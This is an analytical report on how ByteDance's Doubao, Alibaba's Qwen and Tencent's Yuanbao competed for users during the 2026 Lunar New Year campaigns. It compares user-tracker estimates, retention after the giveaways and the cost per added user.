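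GMT8 Press wrote that until then, Tencent's and Alibaba's giveaways had overshadowed ByteDance. Tiger Brokers reported that between 1 and 18 February, Qwen had 190 trending topics on the social network Weibo and Yuanbao had 53. Doubao's work with the gala produced 42, although Seedance brought Doubao additional attention. Online discussion evidently did not reliably predict how many people would open an app on New Year's Eve.

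Doubao 2.0 was a less visible improvement for most users. ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), which uses the model's English name, emphasises long tasks with many steps, complex documents and a price about a tenth that of comparable models. Users of the Doubao app had to select "expert" mode to get the strongest version, according to Huanqiu (2026), a Chinese news site. Few people are likely to have done that to write a New Year greeting, so the new language model probably contributed little to the peak.

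### What put Doubao ahead?

Doubao already had enough users to finish first without a giveaway, according to QuestMobile figures published by Wallstreetcn. It had 84 million daily users on 10 February, before it had given anything away, which was more than Qwen or Yuanbao reached on their best days. ByteDance's campaign then widened the lead. Doubao gained 60.5 million daily users by 16 February, only slightly more than the 56.5 million Qwen had gained with its vouchers.

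If AICPB.com's data are right, the holiday gain was decisive, because Doubao had about 25 million daily users in early February, fewer than either rival had at its peak. But QuestMobile's data fit better with the insiders' December figure of over 100 million.

Much of the existing audience came through ByteDance's other apps. TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao reaches 100M DAU with minimal marketing spend* (2025) reported that Doubao had drawn users from Douyin and the news app Toutiao. Insiders said ByteDance had spent less on marketing Doubao than on any of its other products that reached 100 million daily users. But Doubao's place inside Douyin is valuable promotion, even if it isn't counted as marketing spending. Michigan Public describes how Douyin users can message Doubao as they would a friend.

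ByteDance had Douyin all year, however, so Douyin alone does not explain a jump within six days. ByteDance may have promoted Doubao more heavily inside Douyin on New Year's Eve, in which case some of the increase credited to television came from Douyin.

The best evidence for the broadcast's effect is that the busiest minute came when a host invited people to take part. Baidu's experience also suggests that a gala campaign can bring in many people. Its search app went from 160 million daily users to 300 million with the 2019 gala, according to Deep News. But Baidu also gave away a lot of cash that night, probably 900 million yuan. Deep News puts the sum at 9 billion, but the same article overstates the 2026 budgets tenfold and probably makes the same error here.

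Some of the increase would have happened without the gala, because people use AI apps on New Year's Eve to write greetings, make pictures and ask about dumplings. Yuanbao's daily users also peaked on 16 February, as did Qwen's in AICPB's data, although both apps were running their own promotions.

Some of the people the gala brought to Doubao had used it before. The app's weekly users rose to 253 million in the week beginning with the gala, from an average of 179 million since the start of the year, so tens of millions of people must have been either new or returning after a break. The 144.5 million who opened the app on New Year's Eve were fewer than its average weekly users, so they could in principle all have been regular users.

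Apple's chart also suggests that many viewers already had Doubao on their phones. Doubao ranked third among free apps on 17 February, the day after the show, and it should have ranked higher if the gala had mainly led to new downloads. However, the chart doesn't cover Android phones.

The newcomers seem to have used Doubao for more than collecting a prize. Its average user spent 8.7 minutes a day in the app that week, down from 10.2 minutes. If regular users spent as much time as before, the additional 74 million averaged about 5 minutes a day, twice what the same calculation gives for Qwen's newcomers. These estimates are rough because they apply a daily average to weekly users.

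A family television show should also bring in older people. The app tracker Diandian Data found that a much larger share of Doubao's users were over 50 than was usual for similar apps (*Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival*, 2026; "tofu buns" is a mistranslation of "Doubao"). Qwen's milk tea, by contrast, had attracted many people aged 24 to 30. The age figures fit the idea that the gala brought in users, but they describe Doubao's users in general, and older people could equally have found the app through Douyin.

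The effect of the prizes is the hardest to isolate, because ByteDance gave the best ones away during the broadcast. The size of the cash gifts cannot explain why Doubao did better than Qwen, since a typical packet of 1.88 yuan was worth less than a tenth of Alibaba's voucher. But the chance to win a robot may have persuaded many viewers to pick up their phones. Daily user counts for 13 to 15 February, when Doubao was offering cash without the gala, would help show how much cash alone did, but Wallstreetcn gives QuestMobile's daily counts for Doubao only for 10 and 16 February.

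Apart from the prizes, television gave ByteDance an advantage because the gala's hosts could invite people. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had all relied partly on people sharing links in WeChat, and WeChat had blocked those links.

Diandian credits the gala with Doubao's peak and Seedance 2.0 with much of its growth afterwards. Doubao's downloads overtook those of Qwen and Yuanbao only after 16 February, then reached new highs. But Seedance came out four days before the gala, which also used it on stage, so we cannot tell from the timing of the downloads whether people came for the video model or because they had seen Doubao on television.

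## What does the figure of 100 million daily users measure?

The figure is AICPB.com's estimate of how many people used the Doubao app on 16 February 2026, Lunar New Year's Eve. ByteDance announced how many interactions Doubao handled that day, but not how many people used it. QuestMobile and another tracker, Diandian Data, also put the app at 100 million users or more that day, so it very probably had that many. The trackers agree much less about how many users Doubao had two weeks earlier, or about whether Qwen or Yuanbao came second. ByteDance insiders had already claimed 100 million daily users in December 2025, so 16 February was probably not the first day Doubao reached that number by the company's own count.

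### What AICPB found

AICPB's holiday figures compare each app's daily users in early February with its peak on Lunar New Year's Eve. Doubao's daily users roughly quadrupled to over 100 million, Yuanbao's rose steadily from 20 million to 50 million, and Qwen's went from under 10 million to 30 million.

Che and Goh called this a private survey, which suggests that somebody asked people what they used. AICPB seems to work differently. Chow writes in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app* that Li Bangzhu founded the site, which tracks the popularity of AI products. Its monthly ranking for March 2025 combined data from Apple's and Google's app stores worldwide with data from Chinese Android stores, and left out people who went directly to a chatbot's website, according to Jiang in *Alibaba's Quark surpasses ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek as China's top AI app*. AICPB may have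 changed its method since.

App stores publish rankings, and some show download totals, but outsiders can't work out from either how many people opened an app on a particular day. AICPB must have some way of estimating daily users from this data, but the news reports don't explain it or give a margin of error. The figures are round (20, 30, 50 and 100 million), so a difference of a few million may not mean much.

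AICPB's findings also included at least one number that came from a company. Che and Goh attribute the total of nearly 200 million Qwen orders to AICPB's data, but it was Alibaba's own count. AICPB's estimate of 50 million daily users for Yuanbao may also have drawn on a company's figure, since Tencent had announced more than 50 million on 18 February, a week before AICPB published. If AICPB took that announcement into account, its estimate doesn't confirm Tencent's figure.

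### The trackers side by side

QuestMobile seems to follow individual users or their phones. Chow reports its finding that almost 40 per cent of the people who left DeepSeek in May 2025 switched to Doubao, which nobody could work out from the two apps' total user numbers alone. QuestMobile also measures how often people open AI apps, an average of 92.7 times a month by May 2026 (TechNode, 2026). It most likely monitors a large sample of phones and scales up the results, but neither article describes how it collects its data.

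QuestMobile's ranking of AI apps excludes the assistants that phone makers install on their own phones, according to a note reported in Ifeng's *Doubao Passes 380 Million Monthly Users in the First Half* (2026). QuestMobile also counts assistants built into other apps, such as Ernie in Baidu's search app, separately.

MoonFox, another Chinese data company, also put Doubao first. Nikkei Asia reported that Yuanbao was close behind and Qwen overtook DeepSeek. The article gives no daily counts and does not explain how MoonFox measured use. It reports that the four apps had more than 70 per cent of China's chatbot market, but not whether that is a share of users, downloads or time.

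The table compares the counts before the holiday peak with the peaks themselves. All figures are daily users unless marked otherwise.

| App | AICPB | QuestMobile | MoonFox | The company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, before | About 25 million, early February (calculated) | 78.7 million, 7 February | No figure | No figure |
| Doubao, peak | Over 100 million, 16 February | 144.5 million, 16 February | First place | 1.9 billion interactions |
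| Yuanbao, before | 20 million, early February | 7 million, January | No figure | No figure |
| Yuanbao, peak | 50 million, 16 February | 40.5 million, 16 February | Second place | Over 50 million |
| Qwen, before | Under 10 million, early February | 7.07 million, 5 February | No figure | No figure |
| Qwen, peak | 30 million, 16 February | 73.5 million, 7 February | Third place | Over 130 million shoppers from 6 to 17 February |

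The figure of 78.7 million for Doubao comes from the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's article on the subsidy war, which does not name the tracker. It is almost certainly QuestMobile's, because the digest pairs it with QuestMobile's figure for Qwen on the same day. QuestMobile data that Reuters published imply that Doubao had about 81.5 million users the day before.

The other is Qwen's starting point, which Wallstreetcn puts at about 17 million daily users. But Wallstreetcn also gives 17 million as the app's average number of weekly users since the start of the year, so the daily figure is probably a mislabelled weekly one. If Qwen really started from 7.07 million daily users, it gained about 66 million by its peak, not the 56.5 million Wallstreetcn reports. That would exceed the 60.5 million Doubao gained between 10 and 16 February.

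The two figures for Yuanbao's starting point are easier to reconcile. QuestMobile's 7 million is for January, while AICPB's 20 million is for early February, when Tencent was already giving away cash, so both could be right.

### Who came second?

AICPB and MoonFox both put Yuanbao second and Qwen third. QuestMobile reverses them, with Qwen's peak 33 million above Yuanbao's.

Part of this disagreement could come from comparing different days. In QuestMobile's data, Qwen peaked on 7 February, the day after Alibaba's vouchers came out, and Yuanbao peaked on 16 February, New Year's Eve. Wallstreetcn gives no QuestMobile count for Qwen on New Year's Eve, so Yuanbao may have been ahead that day. But the choice of day can't explain all of the disagreement, because QuestMobile counted 127 million people using Qwen in the week beginning 16 February, more than twice as many as used Yuanbao in its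 best week.

Alibaba's order figures offer a rough test of the two counts. Users placed about 21 million orders a day from 7 to 11 February. If AICPB is right that Qwen never had more than 30 million daily users, at least about 70 per cent of them would have had to buy something on an average day, assuming one order per buyer. QuestMobile estimated that 19.7 million of Qwen's 73.5 million users, or 27 per cent, took part in the campaign on 7 February.

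A rate of 70 per cent could be right, since the tea was free and some people will have ordered more than once a day. AICPB's date for the peak is harder to accept. Orders fell by about two thirds after 11 February, but Qwen's busiest day in AICPB's data was 16 February. People may have opened the app that evening to write greetings, but it would be surprising if more people did that than had opened it earlier for free drinks.

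QuestMobile's estimate for Qwen is therefore more believable, and Qwen probably had the second-highest peak. The evidence would be weaker if QuestMobile had also adjusted its estimates to fit Alibaba's announcements. For Yuanbao, AICPB's estimate is closer to Tencent's own figure, but Tencent had a strong incentive to announce the highest number it could defend.

### Did Doubao's users really quadruple?

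A fourfold rise to 100 million implies that Doubao had about 25 million daily users in early February, but QuestMobile counted 78.7 million on 7 February, more than three times as many.

Rounding does not explain the gap. "Over 100 million" could mean well above that, but even if the true peak was QuestMobile's 144.5 million, a quarter of it is 36 million, less than half of QuestMobile's count for 7 February. If Doubao had started from 78.7 million users and quadrupled, it would have had 315 million on New Year's Eve, more than the 253 million QuestMobile counted over that entire week.

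Weekly figures allow a stricter check. Everyone in a weekly count opened the app on at least one day, so the seven daily counts for that week must add up to at least the weekly count. QuestMobile put Doubao's average weekly users since the start of the year at 179 million, but seven days at 25 million come to only 175 million. An average of 25 million daily users would therefore be slightly too low, even if everyone opened Doubao only once a week.

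QuestMobile's own figures are consistent with each other. If the app had 84 million daily users, as QuestMobile counted for 10 February, the average weekly user would have opened it on 3.3 days out of seven, which is plausible for an app people use for homework and everyday questions.

This arithmetic proves only that the two trackers cannot both be right about early February, but the December reports are evidence against AICPB's figure. If Doubao had more than 100 million daily users in December and 25 million at the start of February, it lost three quarters of them in about five weeks. Over the same period, QuestMobile's weekly count rose from 155 million in mid-December to an average of 179 million in the new year.

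A baseline of 25 million would fit Doubao a year earlier, when AICPB estimated that it had almost 100 million monthly users. AICPB's estimate may have lagged behind the app's growth, or the fourfold rise may refer to something narrower, such as one type of phone, but both explanations are guesses. QuestMobile counted an 84 per cent rise in Doubao's daily users between 7 and 16 February. That is still a very large increase in nine days, but the app was already popular and had an unusually large audience for one evening.

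### Why counts of the same app differ

Some of the reasons are documented, because trackers or the journalists who use their data describe what the count includes. The clearest is that some counts include websites and others don't. AICPB left them out in 2025. Du and Luo (2026), in *AI Apps' Half-Year Exam*, used data from the firm Xsignal, which counts Doubao's app and website together, and reported 528 million monthly users for June 2026. QuestMobile's figure for the app at about that time was 382 million. Xsignal's figure is 38 per cent higher, although the two firms' methods may account for part of the difference.

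In its *Monthly Report on Users of China's Leading AI, April 2026* (2026), the research firm iResearch defines daily use more broadly, to include apps, websites and individuals' use of an API, a connection through which a person's own software sends requests to the AI model. The firm publishes the result as an index. It divides each company's daily users by the average for all the companies on its list and multiplies by 100, so a company with twice the average scores 200. The index ranks the companies but does not show how many people used any of them.

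Trackers also have to decide which products count as AI apps. Alibaba's Quark came first in AICPB's ranking of China's AI apps for March 2025, with nearly 150 million monthly users. Alibaba had recently turned Quark from a cloud-storage and search service into an AI assistant, and some of its users were presumably still opening it to get their stored files. Quark did not affect AICPB's holiday figures, which covered only three chatbots.

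A user figure may also count devices rather than people, as Li Chao's (2025) iResearch report, *Traffic Analysis of AI Apps in China*, does. Someone who uses Doubao on a phone and a tablet then counts as two users, and a couple who share a phone count as one. More people own two devices than share one, so a count of devices should usually be higher than a count of people.

Li Chao gives Doubao 74.1 million monthly devices in March 2025, a year before the holiday contest. That is a quarter fewer than the almost 100 million users AICPB reported for the same month. Li Chao also put DeepSeek ahead of Doubao, with more than 100 million devices, whereas AICPB put it behind, with around 77 million users. AICPB's count was worldwide, which might explain its higher figure for Doubao. But a worldwide count should have raised DeepSeek's figure more, because DeepSeek was famous abroad by then.

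None of these documented differences can explain the pattern in February 2026. AICPB's peaks are lower than QuestMobile's for Doubao and Qwen but higher for Yuanbao. A rule such as leaving out websites could lower an app's count but never raise it. The cause must affect the apps differently, and explanations of what it is are conjecture.

One possible explanation is the make-up of a panel, a sample of people or phones used to represent the whole population. If a tracker monitors 100,000 phones out of a billion, each one stands for 10,000. If 8,000 of them open Doubao on a given day, the tracker reports 80 million users. With a random sample of that size, chance would usually move the estimate by less than 2 million in either direction, far too little to explain the difference between 79 million and 25 million.

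The bigger risk is a panel that does not represent the country's population. If it has too few phones owned by people over 50, it will underestimate the use of an app that is popular with them. Trackers can correct for this by giving those phones more weight, but they need to know which groups are underrepresented. That was harder during the holiday because the companies were trying to attract people who had not used AI apps before. QuestMobile probably uses a panel, but how well it represents older or rural users is unknown.

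AICPB may have a different problem, because app-store data should be better at showing how many people have installed an app than how often they open it. If so, its monthly counts should be closer to other trackers' than its daily counts are, and there is some sign of this. *China's hottest AI bot?* (Jiang, 2024) gives AICPB's count of Doubao's monthly users as 51 million. *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November* (Peng) gives QuestMobile's count for November 2024 as 56 million.

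Qwen's figures for February 2026 show a similar pattern. AICPB gave it 203 million monthly users worldwide, which the English text of a report by Yicai (2026) misstates as 2.03 billion. QuestMobile counted up to 165 million in a single week, so its monthly total must have been at least that high. These monthly figures do not obviously conflict, but the two sources' peak daily figures, 30 million and 73.5 million, are far apart. Monthly counts are hardly reliable either, since Xsignal gave Qwen 322 million for the same month.

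Trackers may also differ on what counts as opening an app. A phone can wake an app in the background to fetch a notification, even if the owner never opens it. A tracker that counted this would report far more daily users than one that required the app to be on the screen. It is unknown whether any of these firms counts background activity.

### Was 16 February the first time?

The earlier claim comes from the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. KrASIA, which published the English version, described the milestone as official and wrote that multiple sources had confirmed it. But the article quotes no announcement from ByteDance, and the only source it describes is an unnamed insider. People inside the company could see the real numbers, but they also had a reason to publicise a high one, since ByteDance was about to begin a contest with two fast-growing rivals.

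It is unclear whether the sources meant an average over several weeks or the count on a single good day. Doubao had a popular photo tool at the time, the "three-frame collage", and KrASIA reports that tools of this kind were bringing in millions of downloads a day, so a short-lived peak above 100 million is quite possible.

QuestMobile's February figures are closer than AICPB's to the December claim, but its counts for 7 and 10 February are both well under 100 million. By then ByteDance's rivals were spending heavily to draw users away, and Doubao may have lost some to Qwen. Schools were also closing for the winter break, and students made up 30 per cent of generative AI users in CNNIC's survey, so fewer people may have needed help with homework.

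The simplest explanation is that ByteDance counted more than the phone app. If website users added 38 per cent to daily use, as they seem to have done for monthly use in June, QuestMobile's 78.7 million would become about 109 million. ByteDance could also have included people who message Doubao inside Douyin or use it on the newly launched Doubao smartphone. There is no direct evidence that ByteDance counted any of these groups, and the 38 per cent comes from comparing two different firms' figures. Still, the calculation shows that ByteDance's and QuestMobile's counts could both be accurate.

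Outside the company, AICPB and Diandian Data both date the milestone to 16 February, New Year's Eve, with Diandian Data counting users in China. But QuestMobile reported 84 million daily users on 10 February and 144.5 million on the 16th, so Doubao may have passed 100 million on the 13th, when ByteDance started handing out cash, or on either of the next two days.

Doubao had probably passed 100 million daily users by the end of December 2025, counting every way of using it. The phone app alone may well have first passed that number in the days around the gala. Doubao kept growing and had passed 200 million daily users by September 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao's general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026).

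## Did the new users stay?

Yuanbao lost most of its new users within days. Qwen still had about a third of its gain in daily users at the end of September 2026. Doubao kept growing all year, and on 30 September it had 181 million daily users, a quarter more than on the night of the gala. But it was already growing before the holiday, so the campaign can explain only part of that increase.

### The first week after the gala

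Retention is the share of users gained in a campaign who still use the app after it ends. To measure it properly, a tracker has to follow those users over time. The figures published by AICPB.com and QuestMobile are totals for different days, so they can't be used to tell whether the people using an app in late February were the ones who had come for the red packets.

Che and Goh reported AICPB's estimate that Qwen still had 22 million daily users on 21 February, five days after its peak of 30 million. That is 73 per cent of the peak, but it includes the almost 10 million daily users Qwen had before the vouchers came out. Excluding those users, Qwen kept about 12 million of the 20 million it had gained, or 60 per cent.

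The table makes both calculations for each app. QuestMobile's starting points are for January (Yuanbao), 5 February (Qwen) and 10 February (Doubao).

| App and tracker | Daily users before | Peak | Afterwards | Share of peak kept | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AICPB | Under 10 million | 30 million | 22 million | 73% | About 60% |
| Qwen, QuestMobile | 7 million | 73.5 million | Roughly 40 million | 54% | About 50% |
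| Yuanbao, QuestMobile | 7 million | 40.5 million | Close to the January level | Under 20% | Almost none |
| Doubao, QuestMobile | 84 million | 144.5 million | Above the earlier level | Over 58% | Some |

The trackers agree on the broad pattern. AICPB also found that Yuanbao's daily users fell the most sharply of the three. QuestMobile's count for Qwen fell further than AICPB's, partly because it started from an earlier peak on 7 February, when the free drinks were new. AICPB's count peaked on 16 February, after the rush for them had passed.

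Doubao's daily users were bound to fall from 144.5 million, because no ordinary evening could draw as many people as the gala. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of the Morgan Stanley research, the number settled clearly above its level before the holiday, and the bank took this as evidence that some of the newcomers were staying.

Weekly figures can hide a collapse like Yuanbao's. Its weekly users rose throughout the campaign and peaked at 56 million in the week of 16 to 22 February, even though people began leaving in large numbers that week. Someone who opened Yuanbao on New Year's Eve and never again still counts as a user for that week.

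### Why Qwen's vouchers make its retention hard to judge

AICPB said Qwen "showed the strongest retention by focusing on practical, everyday use cases". A simpler explanation is that Alibaba was still paying people to use it. Alibaba extended its vouchers twice, eventually to 3 March, so Qwen users could still get a free or heavily discounted drink when AICPB took its reading on 21 February.

Tencent's main giveaway ended on 17 February, although Morgan Stanley says it ended on the 23rd. Either way, the biggest prizes were gone by 21 February, so comparing Qwen with Yuanbao on that date means comparing an app that was still handing out vouchers with one that had given away most of its money. The date also fell within the nine-day holiday, when people had more free time than usual.

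Morgan Stanley ranked Qwen first for retention, ahead of Doubao and Yuanbao, but warned that this was partly due to Qwen's extended voucher period and that retention would only be properly tested after the vouchers ended. According to Longport's summary of the same research, the longer voucher period kept up Qwen's user numbers.

The vouchers probably don't explain all of the rise in Qwen's users since early February. Users placed an average of about 6.7 million orders a day between 12 and 23 February. If each order came from a different person, buyers made up about 30 per cent of the 22 million people AICPB counted on the 21st. Without them, around 15 million remain, still well above the number Qwen had in early February. But this calculation assumes that orders on the 21st were about average, and it leaves out people who opened the app to look at the offers and bought nothing.

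Alibaba does not appear to have started another giveaway in March, which would have made later figures just as hard to interpret. KrASIA's article on its Qwen subsidies, from about 30 March, describes only the holiday campaign. By late May, payments through Alipay's AI service had fallen to about a tenth of their February rate, which also suggests that Alibaba was no longer giving away drinks on a similar scale. Smaller discounts may have continued, since Alibaba's shopping services run promotions all year.

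### Time spent in Doubao and Yuanbao

If newcomers open an app, collect a prize and leave, average time per user should fall. It fell in both Doubao and Yuanbao, but about twice as much in Yuanbao.

Doubao's average daily use fell by 15 per cent in the week of the gala, from 10.2 minutes to 8.7. Yuanbao's was 6.7 minutes in the first week of its campaign, 5.8 in the second and 7.0 in the third. Its average over the three weeks was about 32 per cent below January's, which must have been around 9.6 minutes.

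Total use of Doubao may have risen despite the lower average. The app had 41 per cent more weekly users than its average for the year so far. If people opened it on as many days as before, the total time spent in it rose by about a fifth.

Time spent in Yuanbao did not predict whether its new users would stay. Its 40.5 million users averaged 7.0 minutes a day during the week of the gala. If its 7 million January users still spent 9.6 minutes a day, the newcomers spent about 6.5. The same method gives about 6.6 minutes for Doubao's newcomers, though weekly figures suggested only about 5. Yuanbao's newcomers therefore spent about as long in their app as Doubao's did, or longer, yet they were the ones who left. They had spent time entering prize draws and making pictures to earn extra draws, and they had little reason to open the app once the draws ended.

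*QuestMobile Releases Third-Quarter Report on China's AI App Market* (Yang, 2026) reports that by September, Doubao users averaged 132.5 minutes a month in the app, compared with 78.6 minutes for Yuanbao users. Doubao users averaged 72.0 uses a month, and Yuanbao users 38.7.

These monthly averages can't be compared directly with February's daily ones, because most people don't open the app every day. But Doubao's can be roughly converted. It had 419 million monthly users in September and 181 million daily users on the last day of the month, so the average user opened it on about 13 days. Spread over 13 days, its monthly average of 132.5 minutes comes to 10.2 minutes a day, the same as before the holiday. The exact match is partly luck, because the calculation uses one day's count for the whole month. Still, Doubao had added a huge number of users by then, with no obvious lasting drop in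 how long people spent in the app on the days they used it.

Doubao's most recent growth was less impressive. It gained users over the summer, but the average time each spent in the app fell by roughly the same proportion, so the total time barely changed. Guandian New Media's *QuestMobile Report Says Battle for AI App Gateway Is Nearing Its End* (2026) reports that Doubao's monthly time per user fell by 7.8 per cent between June and September, while DeepSeek's rose by 9.5 per cent, to 136.7 minutes.

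### User numbers from March to November

QuestMobile and Xsignal both published monthly user figures during 2026, but the two sets aren't directly comparable because Xsignal also counts users of Doubao's website. The table gives monthly users in millions.

| Tracker | Month | Doubao | Qwen | DeepSeek | Yuanbao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestMobile | March | 345 | No figure | No figure | 57 |
| QuestMobile | May | 382 | 167 | 130 | No figure |
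| QuestMobile | September | 419 | 158 | 123 | No figure |
| Xsignal | January | About 330 (calculated) | 72 | About 139 | No figure |
| Xsignal | February | No figure | 322 | No figure | No figure |
| Xsignal | June | 528 | Over 200 | About 165 (calculated) | Under 100 |
| Xsignal | July | 529 | 177 | 139 | No figure |

TechNode dates the second row to May. Ifeng Tech's *QuestMobile Publishes Ranking of AI-Native Apps* (2026) gives the same three numbers in a ranking for the first half of the year, so they may be for June instead.

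According to QuestMobile, Doubao gained 74 million monthly users between March and September. QuestMobile counted 499 million users of AI-native apps (apps built around AI from the start) in May and 546 million in September. Doubao reached about 77 per cent of them in both months, so it grew about as fast as the market.

Doubao's daily figures are less certain. TechNode, citing the Chinese business outlet LatePost, reported on 23 September that Doubao had passed 200 million daily users. QuestMobile's figure a week later was 181 million, about a tenth lower. The higher number may include use outside the phone app or come from an unusually busy day.

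Du and Luo report that Qwen's monthly users fell from 322 million in February to between 170 and 190 million after the holiday, then rose above 200 million in June. In July they dropped by 14.55 per cent, probably because schools had closed for the summer rather than because the last of the voucher users were leaving. Du and Luo's figures show that DeepSeek, which had given away no vouchers, lost 15.9 per cent of its users in the same month, and ByteDance's study app, Doubao Aixue, lost 40 per cent. Students are a large share of the people who use AI in China.

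Qwen had 29 million daily users on 30 September, according to QuestMobile. That was 39 per cent of its peak and about four times its level on 5 February, the day before the vouchers fully launched, so Qwen had kept about a third of its gain. Xsignal's monthly figures are slightly better, with about 42 per cent of February's gain left in July. Monthly counts should look better because they include people who open an app only occasionally.

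Qwen had many such people. The same calculation that gives 13 days a month for Doubao gives between five and six for Qwen. According to the newspaper National Business Daily (2026), the average user opened Qwen fewer than 20 times in September, about half as often as Yuanbao's average user. Qwen retained users better than Yuanbao did after the holiday, but Yuanbao's remaining users were more active, probably because most of the casual ones had already left.

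Yuanbao's numbers are the least certain. QuestMobile counted 57 million users in March, half of what Tencent had announced in February, while Xsignal put the app above 100 million into the spring and below that by June. Both trackers show a decline, and Du and colleagues reported that Yuanbao's monthly users fell in August for the second month running. Ernie's separate app was smaller still, with fewer than 5 million monthly users in June. By September, its users were opening it fewer than 20 times a month on average, about as rarely as Qwen.

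### How much of the growth came from the holiday?

Nobody can observe how the apps would have grown without the giveaways. The two rough guides are each app's growth before February and the growth of DeepSeek, which ran no giveaway.

Doubao was already growing quickly. QuestMobile counted 56 million monthly users in November 2024 and 345 million in March 2026, an average gain of 18 million a month. From March to September 2026, the average gain was about 12 million a month. If the holiday campaign had permanently sped up Doubao's growth, the later average should be higher. The campaign could still have caused a one-time jump in users, followed by more ordinary growth.

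The weekly figures allow a rough estimate of that lift. Doubao had 155 million weekly users in mid-December and averaged 179 million in the new year. If it had kept adding users at that rate, it would have had about 195 million in the week of the gala. QuestMobile counted 253 million, nearly 60 million more. The estimate covers only one exceptional week, and some of the extra users will have opened the app only once, for a prize draw.

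Xsignal's figures suggest a bigger and longer-lasting effect. By its count, Doubao rose from about 330 million monthly users in January to around 500 million in March, the month after the holiday, then grew very little up to July. The gala could explain the timing of this rise, but so could ByteDance's new models, especially the video model Seedance 2.0. Students also went back to school between January and March.

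Comparing Doubao with DeepSeek seems at first to avoid this problem, since both were exposed to the same school terms and growing interest in AI. According to Xsignal, DeepSeek's monthly users rose by about 19 per cent between January and June, while Doubao's rose by nearly 60 per cent. If Doubao had grown only as fast as DeepSeek, it would have had about 135 million fewer monthly users in June.

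That is almost certainly too much to credit to the holiday. The comparison works only if the two apps would otherwise have grown at the same rate, but they had been moving in opposite directions for most of 2025. DeepSeek's weekly users fell from a peak of 97 million early that year to 81.6 million in December, while Doubao overtook it and kept growing. The giveaways may also have drawn people away from DeepSeek, making its growth weaker than it would have been without them. The 135 million is better treated as an upper limit, with the real effect probably well below it.

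The case that the holiday mattered is stronger for Qwen. The app was new and growing fast from a small base, with weekly users roughly doubling between mid-December and the start of the year. Sinolytics, a consultancy that used QuestMobile's data, found that Qwen's monthly users grew faster than those of any other leading AI app between January and March. Growth then stopped, and Qwen stayed at the level it had reached after the vouchers ran out. If it had been growing mainly because people were discovering it for themselves, it should have kept growing in the spring. Du and Luo's July figure for Qwen is still almost two and a half times January's, while DeepSeek was back where it had started the year.

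Alibaba may have brought some of this growth forward. Someone who tried Qwen in February for a free milk tea might otherwise have tried it in May, and the user count by summer would be the same either way. If many people were like that, the campaign's lasting effect was smaller than the jump in users.

Yuanbao kept little of its gain in daily users after February. It had more monthly users in March than the previous September, when it had about 33 million, but Tencent had kept improving and promoting the app in between, so the red packets may have contributed little to that increase. By November Tencent had cut its spending on Yuanbao and was gaining AI users through other products. Weixi Zhibei (2026) reported in *Xiaowei Reaches 30 Million Daily Users*, from the company's results call on 18 November, that Xiaowei, the assistant inside WeChat, had 30 million daily users. Tencent's office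 assistant, WorkBuddy, had more than 10 million, and ByteDance's rival product, Doubao Work, had over 8 million, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*. Neither company reported how many of these people had first tried its AI during the holiday.

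## What did the contest cost, and did it pay?

The four holiday campaigns probably cost between 6 and 8 billion yuan, not counting whatever ByteDance paid for its part in the gala. None of the companies has shown that it earned the money back. The giveaways were small compared with the continuing cost of AI. Tencent's holiday giveaway cost 1 billion yuan, while its new AI products reduced its adjusted operating profit by about 34 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026.

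### Two totals for the same holiday

The 4.5 billion yuan total leaves out ByteDance, which announced no budget. Morgan Stanley estimated that the four companies together spent more than 8 billion yuan, according to Wallstreetcn, or over $1.1 billion, according to Michigan Public. The bank used the announced budgets for Tencent and Baidu, so the difference between its estimate and the 4.5 billion yuan total comes entirely from Alibaba and ByteDance.

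| Company | Announced budget | Morgan Stanley's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 3 billion yuan | Over 5 billion yuan |
| ByteDance | None | Over 1.5 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| Baidu | 0.5 billion yuan | 0.5 billion yuan |
| Total | 4.5 billion yuan | Over 8 billion yuan |

Morgan Stanley estimated Alibaba's spending by multiplying about 200 million orders by the 25-yuan voucher, which gives 5 billion yuan, and assuming some further spending on marketing. The 5 billion figure assumes that every order used a full voucher and that Alibaba paid for all of it. But a 16-yuan drink uses only 16 yuan of a voucher, some repeat customers may have had no voucher left, and shops may have shared the cost.

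Alibaba's budget of 3 billion yuan would cover 120 million orders at 25 yuan each, and Qwen had passed that number by 11 February. If Alibaba kept to its budget for all 200 million orders, it spent an average of 15 yuan on each. It extended the vouchers twice after passing 120 million, so it probably overspent, though perhaps by less than the bank thought. But the bank counted orders only up to 23 February, and people could use their vouchers until 3 March, so the final cost may have been higher.

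The bank valued ByteDance's technology prizes at about 1.5 billion yuan. That figure excludes the cash red packets, the deal with the broadcaster and the computing, and the bank thought the full cost was far higher. With 100,000 prizes, the average is 15,000 yuan each, which is believable for a robot but not for a rice cooker or a smart speaker. A tenfold translation error seems unlikely, because the four estimates add up to 8 billion only if the prizes were worth 1.5 billion. The bank may have used retail prices for goods that manufacturers supplied cheaply in return for publicity.

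### The cost per user

A simple way to compare the campaigns is to divide what each company spent by the number of daily users its app gained between the start of the campaign and the app's peak. Tencent spent 1 billion yuan and Yuanbao gained 33.5 million daily users, which is about 30 yuan per added user. The table shows the same calculation for Alibaba and ByteDance, based on Morgan Stanley's spending estimates and QuestMobile's user counts.

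| Company | Spending | Daily users added at peak | Cost per added user | Added users kept | Cost per user kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 5 billion yuan | 66 million | 75 yuan | 22 million on 30 September | About 230 yuan |
| ByteDance | 1.5 billion yuan | 60.5 million | 25 yuan | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tencent | 1 billion yuan | 33.5 million | 30 yuan | Almost none by late February | Too few to calculate |

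If Alibaba spent only the 3 billion yuan it had announced, its costs fall to 45 yuan per added user and about 140 yuan per user kept. Tencent got far less for its money. If its app Yuanbao kept 1 million of its new daily users, each one cost Tencent 1,000 yuan.

ByteDance's cost per added user depends on how much of Doubao's later growth came from the gala. Doubao had 97 million more daily users at the end of September than on 10 February. If the gala had brought in all of them, each would have cost about 15 yuan, but most would probably have come anyway. If it brought in 10 million, each cost 150 yuan. Both estimates are too low because they count only the prizes.

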